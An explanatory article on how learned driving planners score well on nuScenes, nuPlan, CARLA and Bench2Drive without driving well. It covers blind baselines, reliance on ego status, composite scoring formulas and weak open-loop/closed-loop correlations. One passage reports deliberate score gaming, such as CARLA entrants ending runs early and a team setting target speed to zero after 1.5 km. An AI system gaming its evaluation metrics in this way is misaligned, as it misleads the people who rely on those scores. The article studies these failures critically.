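# How learned driving planners score well on open-loop and closed-loop benchmarks without driving well

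## How driving planners are scored, and what it means to exploit a score

Motion planning is the step in automated driving that determines where the vehicle will go over the next few seconds. A motion planner takes a route and a description of the surroundings and outputs a trajectory, which is a list of future positions with a time for each. Engineers long wrote planners by hand, as rules or as a cost function to minimise. A learned planner is a neural network, usually trained to imitate human drivers in recorded traffic. Some learned planners take the positions of surrounding objects from another system, while end-to-end planners produce a trajectory directly from camera images or lidar (laser range) scans.

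Testing every new planner on public roads would be slow and dangerous, so researchers compare them on benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a fixed set of driving situations, software that runs the planner through them (the test harness), and a formula that turns the result into a score. Researchers largely use these scores to judge which designs count as progress. Since 2023, a series of studies has found planners that match or beat the best scores without having the driving skill the scores are meant to measure.

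### One scene, scored twice

Suppose the ego vehicle, the one the planner under test controls, is travelling at 10 m/s on a straight road, and a car 25 metres ahead is travelling at 5 m/s. In the recording, the human driver held speed for two seconds, then braked at 2 m/s² to match the slower car's speed, stopping the gap from closing with almost 9 metres to spare.

Now suppose a planner that does nothing except extend its present speed in a straight line. Open-loop evaluation compares its trajectory with the recorded human drive and never carries the plan out. The usual measure is displacement error, or L2, the average distance between planned and recorded positions:

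L2 = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖pₜ − hₜ‖

Here pₜ is the planned position at step t, hₜ is the human's position at that step, and T is the number of steps. With a position every half second for three seconds, the errors are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.25 and 1 metre, so the L2 is 0.21 metres. A more careful planner that starts slowing immediately at 1 m/s² would never hit anything, but its L2 at the same moment is 1.69 metres, about eight times as large.

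The harness then advances the recording and puts the ego vehicle back where the human was, at the human's speed. The hold-your-speed planner's error peaks at 3.75 metres just as the braking starts and returns to zero once the human has settled at 5 m/s. Averaged over a 20-second scene, its error is about half a metre.

In closed-loop evaluation, a simulator moves the ego vehicle according to the plan, and the planner makes its next plan from where the vehicle ends up. If the planner doesn't brake, nobody brakes for it, so the gap closes at 5 metres per second and the ego vehicle hits the car ahead after five seconds.

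The toy scene makes the planner look better than it is, because the road is straight and three seconds is short. nuPlan, a benchmark described below, includes a planner of this kind as a baseline. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline scores 22 out of 100 in open loop, where it has to match eight seconds of human driving. In closed loop it scores 32 or 37, depending on the traffic.

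Simulated traffic can be non-reactive or reactive. Non-reactive traffic replays its recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does, so if the planner brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind may drive into it. In nuPlan's reactive traffic, the other vehicles respond by following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula from 2000 that sets acceleration from speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Karnchanachari and colleagues adopted it partly to reduce these false collisions. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded paths because the researchers thought their behaviour too hard to model. Reactive traffic would not have helped the planner in the example, because the slower car responds only to what is in front of it, not to what is coming up behind.

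### The benchmarks

nuScenes is a set of recordings. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, published 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, five and a half hours in all, with data from six cameras, five radars and a lidar, and with every object labelled twice a second. The tasks they set were detecting and tracking objects. Planning was not one of them. Other researchers later made a planning test out of the recordings: the planner gets the sensor data, usually with the ego vehicle's own motion, and predicts about three seconds of driving. They report displacement error and a collision rate, the share of plans that would have hit something. All of this is open-loop, and it is still in use: *MomADv2* (2026), which introduces a new end-to-end planner, gives both figures for nuScenes beside its results on newer benchmarks.

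nuPlan is a much larger collection, 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with a simulator built on top. A test lasts 15 seconds. According to the competition rules that nuPlan (2023) published, the planner receives the map, its route and the last two seconds of everything around it, and has one second to answer with a trajectory at least eight seconds long. It never sees an image. Since it gets the labelled positions of all objects in place of sensor data, it is what the field calls a privileged planner. A standard controller then turns the trajectory into steering and acceleration, which keeps a planner from submitting motions that no car could perform. The same planner can go through the benchmark three ways, and each yields a score from 0 to 100: the open-loop score (OLS), the closed-loop score with non-reactive traffic (CLS-NR) and the closed-loop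 score with reactive traffic (CLS-R).

CARLA is a simulator with rendered graphics, so an end-to-end planner can drive in it in closed loop and get fresh camera images. Its public ranking, the CARLA Leaderboard, has had several versions. Leaderboard 1.0 consists of 100 secret runs averaging 1.7 kilometres, according to *TransFuser* (2022). *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) reports that these runs cover only ten distinct routes in two secret towns, each driven five times in each of two kinds of weather. Leaderboard 2.0 is longer and harder. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) gives average lengths of 8.67 kilometres for its public training routes and 12.39 for its validation routes, with around 100 staged incidents on each route, such as a construction site to pass or a pedestrian stepping out.

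On both versions, the planner may use cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning and a speedometer. It also gets a series of coordinates along the planned route, called target points, each with a command such as "turn left at the intersection". CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* warns that consecutive points can be hundreds of metres apart and that entrants should not rely on them as their main means of navigation.

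*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also runs in CARLA, but uses short routes: 220 of them, each about 150 metres long, with five for each of 44 scenarios. The planner gets sensor input and target points. The benchmark supplies a common training set so that differences in score would come from the method rather than the data. By October 2026, it was the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026).

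The first version of NAVSIM, another benchmark on recorded data, doesn't fit neatly into either the open-loop or the closed-loop category. The planner plans once from a real recording, and the software simulates that plan for a few seconds and checks it for collisions, progress and comfort. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, classes this as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics. That seems right, since the planner never has to plan again from the situation its plan leads to.

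### How the composite scores work

Displacement error is a single quantity in metres, while the nuPlan and CARLA scores combine many quantities, and how they combine them is important to what follows.

Every nuPlan scenario gets a weighted average of some sub-scores multiplied by a set of penalty factors:

scenario score = (product of the multipliers) × (Σ weight × sub-score) / (Σ weights)

The final score is the mean over all scenarios, scaled to 100. The table lists the parts of the closed-loop score, as given in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues. The last column shows an invented case in which the planner follows the slower car safely and covers 80% of the human's distance, but brakes once at 4.5 m/s², harder than the comfort limit of 4.05.

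| Component | Role in the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | multiplier: 0, ½ or 1 | 1 |
| Staying on the drivable area | multiplier: 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Not driving into oncoming traffic | multiplier: 0, ½ or 1 | 1 |
| At least 20% of the human's progress | multiplier: 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Time to collision stays above 0.95 s | weight 5 | 1 |
| Progress relative to the human | weight 5 | 0.8 |
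| Keeping to the speed limit | weight 4 | 1 |
| Comfort | weight 2 | 0 |

The weighted average is (5 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 16 = 0.81, the multipliers are all 1, and the scenario scores 81. If the planner had also hit a traffic cone, it would have scored half that. If it had hit the car ahead, it would have scored zero regardless of the other metrics. A collision counts as at fault only if the ego vehicle hits something stationary, hits something with its front bumper, or is in a side collision while straddling lanes or crossing an intersection. Being hit from behind doesn't lower the score, which is fair because the other car may be replaying a recorded path and unable to react.

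The formula gives some odd results. A planner that makes a quarter of the human's progress, smoothly and without hitting anything, gets (5 + 1.25 + 4 + 2) / 16, or 77 points, four fewer than the reasonable driver in the table who braked hard once. At 19% of the human's progress, it scores zero.

The open-loop score has the same structure. Average and final displacement error have weight 1 each, and average and final heading error have weight 2 each. In the version that Dauner and colleagues describe, each sub-score falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the error grows to 8 metres for displacement or 0.8 radians for heading (nuPlan's own table lists the sub-scores as pass or fail). A plan with an average error of 2 metres, a final error of 4 metres and the right heading throughout therefore scores (0.75 + 0.5 + 2 + 2) / 6, or about 88 out of 100. The one multiplier sets the scenario's score to zero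 if the plan strays too far from the human's path in more than 30% of the moments tested. Otherwise, a planner on a straight road gets at least two thirds of the points if it keeps its heading along the road.

CARLA's main measure is the driving score (DS), which is route completion times an infraction score. Route completion is the percentage of the route's length the vehicle covers. The infraction score starts at 1, and on Leaderboards 1.0 and 2.0 every infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.7 for running a red light, and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A planner that covers 80% of a route, runs one red light and hits one car scores 80 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 33.6. Hitting a second car lowers the score to 20.2.

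Because the factors multiply, almost any planner scores low on a long route with many incidents. Jia and colleagues noted in 2024 that entrants on the second leaderboard were getting fewer than 10 points out of 100, and gave this as a reason for their short routes. They use the same driving score together with a success rate, the share of routes that the planner finishes in time with no infraction. Multiplication also means that a planner can sometimes score higher by stopping early. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, in force since March 2025, the infraction score is now 1 / (1 + the sum of the penalties), with new penalty values. The drive with one red light and one collision now scores 80 / (1 + 0.4 + 0.7), about 38, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

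### What counts as exploiting a score

A planner exploits a score when the score rises, or matches the best known, while the skill it stands for does not. The leaderboard shows the score, but the skill has to be measured another way, such as with a different test, different traffic, or the same test with one input removed. A high score that looks suspicious is not enough evidence, and neither is a rise that could be chance. Chance is a real concern on Leaderboard 2.0, where Zimmerlin and colleagues saw identical planners differ by more than a point between submissions, while the best entry in their comparison scored 6.9.

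The definition of "exploit" deliberately leaves out the cunning that the word suggests. Writers on these benchmarks often confuse four situations: the test does not require the skill, the model has learned a shortcut, somebody chose a behaviour because the formula rewards it, or the planner happens to fit the simulator's assumptions. Only the third requires intent. The four also call for different evidence and different repairs.

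Researchers can check whether a test requires a skill by running a blind baseline, a deliberately simple planner that ignores its surroundings. Jia and colleagues cite one that uses only ego status, meaning the ego vehicle's own motion, with no information about the road or other traffic. On nuScenes, its displacement errors are similar to those of elaborate planners with cameras, partly because about 75% of the frames require only driving straight. A low error on nuScenes is therefore no evidence that a planner uses its cameras, though it is no evidence that the planner ignores them either. The result depends on the data as well as the error formula. When Jia and colleagues computed displacement error on their own recordings, the blind planner was off by 3.64 metres on average, compared with 0.73 metres for the camera-based planner UniAD. In closed loop, the blind planner completed none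 of the 220 routes without an infraction.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training or in the test but not in driving generally, and the fault lies in what a particular network has learned. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe one in their own model, TransFuser++. Its training gave less weight to common target speeds, and the most common was zero. Much of the zero-speed data shows a car waiting at a red light, but some shows moments when the car must stop for a pedestrian. They think that ignoring short braking phases therefore became an easy shortcut for the model, and when they removed the weights, its driving score on a set of short routes rose from 82 to 85. This shortcut lowered the training error but also lowered the test score. A shortcut becomes exploitation only if the test contains the same regularity as the training data, which researchers can check by breaking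 the regularity and seeing whether the driving gets much worse.

The best evidence that designers chose a behaviour because the formula rewards it is what they say or what they wrote into the code. Scores alone can't show this, because a planner that gets stuck at the first construction site completes just as little of the route as one programmed to stop there. When CARLA announced its new formula, the organisers wrote that participants had worked out that ending a run partway gave higher scores, and called such strategies "against the spirit of the leaderboard". Zimmerlin and colleagues state that they set their own model's target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres. They also published the analysis and proposed a different formula, so exploiting a score deliberately need not mean bad faith.

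Fit with the simulator is the hardest of the four to see from outside, because the planner does drive well in the simulator. nuPlan's reactive vehicles follow IDM, and so does one of its baseline planners. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that these shared assumptions may give that planner "an unfair advantage" in closed loop. IDM is two decades older than the benchmark, and it was chosen for both uses because it was simple and well known, not to raise the planner's score. One can measure how much of the score comes from the match by running the planner again among vehicles that follow a different model.

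## Matching the best displacement errors without seeing the road

The planners that led nuScenes in early 2023 devoted most of their components to perception. UniAD detects and tracks road users, maps the lanes and forecasts how everyone will move before it plans. VAD, another camera-based planner, does much of the same work but represents the scene as vectors, which saves computation. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the natural assumption that a better picture of the surroundings leads to a better trajectory by giving a planner no information about its surroundings.

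### AD-MLP: a planner with 21 numbers for input

The planner, AD-MLP, takes 21 numbers as input. Twelve give the ego vehicle's position and heading in the past four frames. Six give its current velocity and acceleration, including how fast it is turning. The last three encode a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. It has two hidden layers of 512 units and an output layer that gives position and heading at six future moments, half a second apart. It has about 283,000 parameters, and one GPU was enough to train it.

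With only the past trajectory as input, AD-MLP had an average L2 error of 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced this to 0.49, adding velocity to 0.35, and adding the command to 0.29. VAD, which used six cameras and ego status, had an error of 0.37. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but Zhai and colleagues point out that this is a difference of two or three plans out of 4,819.

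Their table also lists UniAD at 1.03 metres, more than three times AD-MLP's error, but the two figures aren't comparable because they average L2 error differently. Researchers use two conventions on nuScenes, and *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists UniAD at 1.03 metres under one and 0.69 under the other. UniAD's convention averages the errors at exactly 1, 2 and 3 seconds. VAD's convention, which AD-MLP's figures follow, takes the mean of all errors up to 1 second, up to 2 seconds and up to 3 seconds, then averages those three means. Earlier errors enter more of the means, so the six time steps have weights of 11, 11, 5, 5, 2 and 2 out of 36. The first second carries 61% of the weight and the third second 11%.

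The choice of convention can change a score a lot. In the earlier scene with a slower car ahead, the planner that holds its speed has an L2 error of 0.21 metres as a plain mean over six steps, 0.07 under VAD's convention and 0.33 under UniAD's. VAD's convention puts most of the weight on the early part of the path, where momentum largely determines the vehicle's position, so it favours a planner whose only input is the vehicle's own motion.

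Adding acceleration halved AD-MLP's error, and the same scene helps to explain why. The hold-your-speed planner's error peaks at 3.75 metres, just as the human starts to brake. If the planner also reads the current acceleration and extends the braking, that error falls to 0.04 metres. It still receives no information about the car ahead, but the human saw the car and braked, and the braking is part of the ego status. Ego status therefore carries some of what the human perceived. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) found the same pattern on NAVSIM in *Driving on Memory*. They examined scenes where a planner with no live camera input stopped correctly for a crosswalk or a red light, and in most of them the human was already braking when the test began.

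The command also carries information from the recording. Following common practice on nuScenes, Zhai and colleagues set it to "turn left" or "turn right" whenever the human driver moves more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds. The command is therefore derived from the trajectory that the planner has to predict, whereas in a real car it would come from the navigation system. UniAD and VAD also get such a command, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but it makes the test easier for all the planners.

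The past trajectory drew the most serious objection. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, argue that it may leak the answer, because a human driver, not the planner under test, produced those positions. They also say no existing method uses it, although the table in Zhai and colleagues' paper marks VAD as using it.

"Leak" seems too strong, because the past positions contain nothing from after the moment of planning and any real vehicle can log them. But the past and future positions belong to one continuous human manoeuvre, so the history shows what the human was in the middle of doing. Current speed and acceleration show this too, though to a lesser degree. The main result held when Li and colleagues removed the past trajectory, so it doesn't depend on whether that input counts as a leak.

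### Ego-MLP and the effect of ego status on other planners

Li and colleagues' version, Ego-MLP, gets only velocity, acceleration, yaw and the command. They compared it with an even simpler planner that goes straight at its current speed, and with several configurations of UniAD and VAD. They also built BEV-Planner, a small camera-based network that predicts a trajectory directly from image features, without detection or mapping. The table gives the average L2 error in metres, using VAD's convention, broken down by where each planner receives ego status.

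| Planner | Cameras | No ego status | In the scene encoder only | Also in the planning module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | yes | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| VAD | yes | 1.25 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| BEV-Planner | yes | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Ego-MLP | no | – | – | 0.35 |
| Go straight at current speed | no | – | – | 0.83 |

Without ego status, UniAD and VAD have larger displacement errors than going straight. With ego status in the planning module, they match or nearly match Ego-MLP but don't beat it. Collision rates follow a similar pattern, at 0.37% for Ego-MLP, 0.37% for UniAD and 0.33% for VAD with full ego status, and 1.08% for going straight.

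The "scene encoder only" column covers a route by which ego status reaches the planner that most researchers had overlooked. UniAD and VAD both use a network called BEVFormer to turn camera images into a bird's-eye view, and BEVFormer also takes in motion data from the CAN bus, the vehicle's internal data network. The motion data barely affects detection, where BEVFormer scores 51.7 with it and 51.5 without, but it greatly affects planning, as the table shows. So a planner could appear not to use ego status while still receiving it through BEVFormer.

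### Blank cameras and a false speed

The matching scores don't show what VAD itself relies on. To find out, Li and colleagues altered the inputs to the released model, which had ego status in its planning module, without retraining it.

| Change to VAD's input | Average L2 (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Simulated snow, fog, glare or rain | 0.44–0.45 | 0.26–0.32 |
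| Blank camera images | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Speed × 0.5 | 3.19 | 1.71 |
| Speed × 1.5 | 3.20 | 3.08 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 |

When the planner VAD is given blank images, its detection and mapping scores fall to zero, but its L2 displacement error rises by only 9 centimetres, hardly more than with simulated glare. Halving the speed input while leaving the images intact raises the error by 2.82 metres.

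Halving the speed isn't equivalent to blanking the images, because it gives the planner false information rather than withholding it, and any planner that uses its speed input will make errors when that input is wrong. A good human driver would notice the mismatch with the view outside, but it's not obvious that an imitation-trained network should. Still, if a planner only multiplied speed by time, a speed 50% too low and one 50% too high would produce equal errors, and a speed of zero would produce twice as much. VAD's errors in these three cases are 3.19, 3.20 and 6.16, so its plans lengthen and shorten with the speed input almost exactly as the go-straight planner's would.

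As a control, Li and colleagues also blanked the cameras of the VAD version that has no ego status, and they report the results in the paper's appendix. Its L2 error rose from 1.25 to 4.33 metres, and its collision rate from 1.09% to 7.63%. This shows that VAD's design can use cameras, and that the test registers their loss when the planner has no other source of the same information. In this version, the cameras probably supply the vehicle's speed, among other things, because a network with neither a speedometer nor images can't tell whether it is moving.

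Li and colleagues also saw signs of this during training. When BEV-Planner was given ego status, it converged much faster, and its image features concentrated on the area right around the vehicle, often behind it, instead of the road ahead. They think the network had learned almost nothing useful from the images.

VAD exploits the benchmark through a learned shortcut that also works in the test, though nothing suggests that its designers wanted this or knew about it. AD-MLP is harder to describe as exploiting the benchmark, since Zhai and colleagues built it to find out what the test requires. They call it "an impractical toy", and Jia and colleagues later confirmed on Bench2Drive that it fails in closed loop.

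### Straight roads and what the average hides

Li and colleagues trace the result mainly to the recordings, because 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight. Zhai and colleagues report that nearly 70% of the heading changes in the training set are within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). In the evaluation set, 87% of the samples carry the command to go straight. When the vehicle is driving straight, its current speed predicts most of its motion over the next three seconds, which is how a planner with no learning achieves an error of 0.83 metres. Ego-MLP's lower error of 0.35 metres presumably comes from acceleration, yaw and the command, which indicate when the human driver is about to do something else.

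This mix of scenes can also make perception look harmful. Li and colleagues added a map-perception task to BEV-Planner (without ego status), so that the network had to learn where lanes and road edges are. Average L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, and the overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%. When they split the results by command, the collision rate had fallen from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but risen from 0.40% to 0.91% on straights. The overall rate rose because 87% of the samples were on straights.

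This verdict depends on the mix of turns and straights in the test. Based on those four collision rates, the version with map perception would have the lower overall rate if turns made up more than about 26% of the test, but they make up 13%. With equal numbers of turns and straights, its collision rate would be 0.85%, compared with 1.33% for the other version.

This experiment calls for caution because it has only about 670 turning samples, so the difference in turns comes down to a few dozen collisions at most. The mix of scenes also can't be the whole problem with L2. In turns, collisions fell by two thirds while displacement error rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.89 metres, so a test made up entirely of turns would still have ranked the safer version lower on L2.

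It's also unclear why adding the map task doubled L2 error on straights, from 0.48 to 0.97 metres. Li and colleagues suggest that lane information interferes when there is nothing to decide. They ruled out the map-trained starting weights as the cause, because BEV-Planner did slightly better when it started from those weights without the map task. But the network may have learned planning less well because it had to learn two tasks. If so, the experiment measures the effect of training on a second task more than the value of maps.

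### From a blind planner to a verdict on the score

People cite these results for an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. A planner without any sensors for its surroundings matches the best scores on nuScenes.
2. So the score does not require perception.
3. So a high score is no evidence that a planner perceives anything.

In 2023, Ego-MLP, which plans without seeing the road, matched the L2 error of the best planners that also used ego status, and came close to matching their collision rates. Its plans cross the road edge more often than those of UniAD and VAD, however, so someone defending camera-based planners can fairly reply that those planners learned something Ego-MLP lacks. That reply doesn't defend the L2 score, because if UniAD keeps to the road better than Ego-MLP without having a lower L2 error, then L2 misses something that perception provides.

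The best displacement errors have also fallen below those of the blind baselines. *MOVER* reports an L2 of 0.24 metres with ego status, compared with 0.35 for Ego-MLP and 0.29 for AD-MLP. Some of the best planners may now get something from their cameras that no blind planner has, but beating the blind baselines doesn't establish this. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested Impromptu-VLA, a driving model built on a large vision-language model. It receives a front-camera image, along with its ego status and three seconds of history as text. Its L2 was 0.311 metres with the image and 0.333 without it. (The averaging may differ from Li and colleagues', so a gap of two centimetres to Ego-MLP means little.) A planner can evidently score about as well as the 2023 baselines, or a little better, without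 camera input.

One blind planner that matches the best displacement errors is enough to show that the score does not require perception. But this conclusion holds only for nuScenes, and only when ego status is among the inputs. Without ego status, blanking the cameras more than triples VAD's error. On the more varied recordings of Jia and colleagues, a blind planner failed even in open loop. *DriveE2E* (2025), which introduces a benchmark that rebuilds real traffic in simulation, argues that open-loop evaluation keeps some value when the scenarios are complex enough, though it still considers closed-loop evaluation essential.

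The general claim that a low L2 is no evidence of perception goes too far. A score is evidence of perception to the extent that planners with perception reach it more often than planners without. For planners with ego status on nuScenes, that difference is small enough to ignore. But for a planner with no ego status anywhere in the network, a low L2 does mean it extracts something from its cameras, though perhaps little more than its own speed. Löwens and colleagues add that the blind result shows only how well a planner can score by using regularities in the test, not that perception is unnecessary for driving.

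L2 barely reflects whether a planner is reacting to the right things. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined SparseDrive, another planner that does well on nuScenes, by deleting detected road users from its internal representation one at a time and measuring how far the plan moved. Deleting road users that could physically affect the ego vehicle moved the plan 9.5 times as much on average as deleting those that could not, so SparseDrive does react to traffic. In some frames, however, deleting an irrelevant road user moved the plan as much as deleting a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant ones changed L2 by less than 0.1 metres.

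### Attempts to measure and reduce the reliance

Since then, researchers have tried to design networks that don't rely on ego status so heavily. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, attribute the reliance to mixing ego status into the bird's-eye view too early. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has two branches, one that plans from a bird's-eye view without ego status and one that plans with it. A final module weighs the two according to the scene. On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD's L2 error is 0.47 metres, against 0.61 for a VAD model that they retrained.

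They then repeated the false-speed test. With speed halved, VAD's error rose to 3.05 metres and AdaptiveAD's to 2.41. With speed set to zero, the errors were 5.54 and 4.08. Tang and colleagues conclude that their design significantly reduces the reliance on ego status. AdaptiveAD's errors are smaller, but so was its error with the correct speed. Halving the speed multiplies the error by about five in both planners, and zeroing it multiplies the error by about nine. The closed-loop results on Bench2Drive support their conclusion somewhat better. With speed at zero, VAD loses 67% of its driving score and AdaptiveAD 60%, and with speed 50% too high, the losses are 49% and 40%. AdaptiveAD therefore seems to rely on ego status a bit less than VAD does, but still heavily.

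Large language models may make the problem worse. *OmniDrive* (2025), which adapts such models to driving, reports that ego status improves the nuScenes scores of all methods and that language models overfit to it more easily. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found more mixed results when it masked, in turn, the inputs of two newer models that write out their reasoning before they act. The trajectories depended on both the images and the ego history, but hardly on the written reasoning.

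He et al. went furthest in comparing how degraded images affect open-loop and closed-loop scores. They tested Impromptu-VLA on nuScenes and in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that stages imminent collisions and awards up to five points for avoiding them or slowing down. Removing the image raised L2 error by 7.1% and lowered the NeuroNCAP score by 14.6%. Reducing image resolution by 75% raised L2 error by only 2.3% but lowered the NeuroNCAP score by 27.2%. In one staged scene with a stationary vehicle in the lane, the model slowed down when it had the image. Without the image, it roughly followed the path the human had driven in the original recording, where the lane was clear.

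This is the right kind of comparison, but the closed-loop results are noisier than they appear from the headline numbers. Even with perfect images, the model collided in 76.6% of the runs and scored only 1.56 points. A blurred image hurt it more than no image, and one way of scrambling the image features raised the score by 8%. He and colleagues tested only one model, and a model that drives this badly isn't ideal for measuring how much good driving depends on vision. The L2 result is firmer, since none of their perturbations raised L2 error by more than 7.1%.

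Ego status is still a legitimate input, since a vehicle must know its own speed to brake properly. Whether it helps depends on how the planner learns. *DriveMLP* (2026) includes a small experiment on nuPlan, scored in closed loop with non-reactive traffic. Two planners trained to imitate recorded drives got worse when they received ego status, one slightly (54.9 to 53.6) and the other clearly (61.3 to 54.8). A planner trained by reinforcement learning in closed loop improved from 78.8 to 90.4. One plausible reason is that in imitation learning the ego status always comes from a human who has already reacted correctly, whereas in closed-loop training it comes from the planner's own driving, so continuing the same motion leads to crashes that the planner can learn from.

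The NAVSIM benchmark makes it harder to score well without seeing the road. It filters out scenes that a constant-velocity planner handles well, and it scores planners in a short simulation instead of by displacement error. Löwens and colleagues report that a planner given only ego status scores 66.4 on NAVSIM, while DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, scores 93.7. In 2023, there was no such gap on nuScenes between planners with and without cameras.

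### Displacement error on nuScenes in 2026

Researchers still report nuScenes L2, and some still lead with it. *Relationally Grounded Latent World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates planning on nuScenes by L2 and collision rate. *PrismAD* (2026) uses the same two as its main open-loop metrics, but also tests on a turns-only subset of nuScenes and in closed loop in NeuroNCAP. *VLGA* (2026) uses an asterisk in its nuScenes table to mark every method that uses recorded ego status. Other papers give L2 less prominence. *DeepSight* (2026) reports its L2 error of 0.33 metres as an additional result on real data, and *CodeWAM* (2026) moves L2 to an appendix, with the warning that it measures agreement with recorded motion, not the quality of closed-loop driving. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Guan, Liu and colleagues conclude that displacement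 metrics alone provide limited evidence of safe driving.

*MOVER* shows that the criticism has changed practice, but only partly. Its abstract leads with nuScenes L2, but the paper cites Li and colleagues and treats the version without ego status in the planning module as its primary result. That version has an L2 of 0.28 metres, only 4 centimetres more than the version with it. The planner can still get the car's speed, however, because CAN-bus data enter the bird's-eye view upstream, as the paper openly states. The small gap therefore doesn't show that the planner can do without speed, and the result should be compared with the VAD configuration that scored 0.72 metres, not the one that scored 1.25 with no ego status at all.

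## Why predicting a human's trajectory is not the same as driving

The blind planners show that a low displacement error does not require perception. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) examined a separate question five years before AD-MLP: whether planners that predict the human's path more accurately also drive better. It measured prediction and driving in the same models.

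### Steering error and driving in CARLA

"On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models" (2018) trained 45 neural networks in the CARLA simulator to imitate an automated expert that knew the exact positions of everything around it. The networks differed in depth, loss function and amount of training data, among other things. Each took a camera image, the current speed and a navigation command, and produced a steering angle, while the expert's rules controlled the throttle and brake.

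Codevilla and colleagues measured open-loop error, which they call offline error, as the mean squared difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's on recorded drives. They measured driving mainly by the share of 25 trips that the network completed in a town and weather it had not seen in training. The correlation between the two, ignoring its sign, was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. They computed it only for the half of the models with the lower offline errors. This tends to reduce a correlation because those models are more alike, but anyone choosing a model would choose from that half.

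Two models had similar average offline errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Average error can hide such failures because one second of bad steering in a bend barely changes the average over minutes of good steering.

Changing the test data helped most. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments where the researchers had disturbed the expert's steering and it had to recover. Adding images from two side cameras, pointing 30 degrees left and right, raised it to 0.77. A side camera shows roughly what the front camera would see if the car had turned off course, so these images test what a network would do after a mistake. For comparison, the correlation between trips completed and kilometres driven per infraction, two measures of actual driving, was also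 0.77.

Changing the error formula also helped, even with ordinary recordings from the front camera. Absolute error reached 0.61, and counting how often the network confused left, right and straight ahead reached 0.65. Thresholded relative error, the share of moments when the steering angle is off by more than a set fraction of the expert's angle, reached 0.64. Neither weighting errors by speed nor adding them up over successive moments improved on plain absolute error. Codevilla and colleagues also simulated 12 of the choices a developer makes when tuning a model. Selecting by squared error identified the best driver in 6 of them, and selecting by thresholded relative error did so in 10.

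### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that the planners with the best open-loop scores on nuPlan tended to drive badly, and vice versa. This is worse than a weak correlation, which would still leave prediction error as a poor but usable guide.

The main comparison is between IDM, the car-following formula, and PDM-Open, a small network of the same type as AD-MLP. PDM-Open's inputs are the centerline of its route for the next 120 metres and the ego history, which consists of the vehicle's positions, velocities and accelerations over the past two seconds. It receives no information about other road users. The last row of the table gives the results of submitting the recorded human trajectory as the plan.

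| Planner | Setting or input | OLS | CLS-R | CLS-NR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | maximum acceleration 1 m/s² | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| IDM | maximum acceleration 0.1 m/s² | 48 | 54 | 66 |
| PDM-Open | current ego status only | 69 | 51 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | with ego history | 72 | 38 | 34 |
| PDM-Open | with centerline | 85 | 54 | 53 |
| PDM-Open | with centerline and ego history | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| Log replay | the recorded human trajectory | 100 | 80 | 94 |

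With both inputs, PDM-Open scored higher in open-loop evaluation than every other planner in the study, including two elaborate networks, Urban Driver (82) and GC-PGP (83). Ego status alone had been enough on nuScenes, but it was not enough here because a planner has to know where the road goes to plan eight seconds ahead.

Dauner and colleagues describe the two scores as negatively correlated. Across the six planners they tested, excluding a hybrid described below, the rank correlation between OLS and CLS-R comes to −0.77. But six planners is a small sample, and a change can improve both scores, as adding the centerline to PDM-Open did.

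Even a planner that predicted the human's trajectory perfectly would lose points in closed-loop simulation. In the log-replay row, the human's own trajectory scores 94 out of 100 in non-reactive traffic, partly because nuPlan's controller sometimes drifts from the trajectory it should follow. The same trajectory scores only 80 in reactive traffic, presumably because the other cars no longer do what the human was responding to. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scores 92 in reactive traffic even though its open-loop score is only 42.

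### How the two scores come apart

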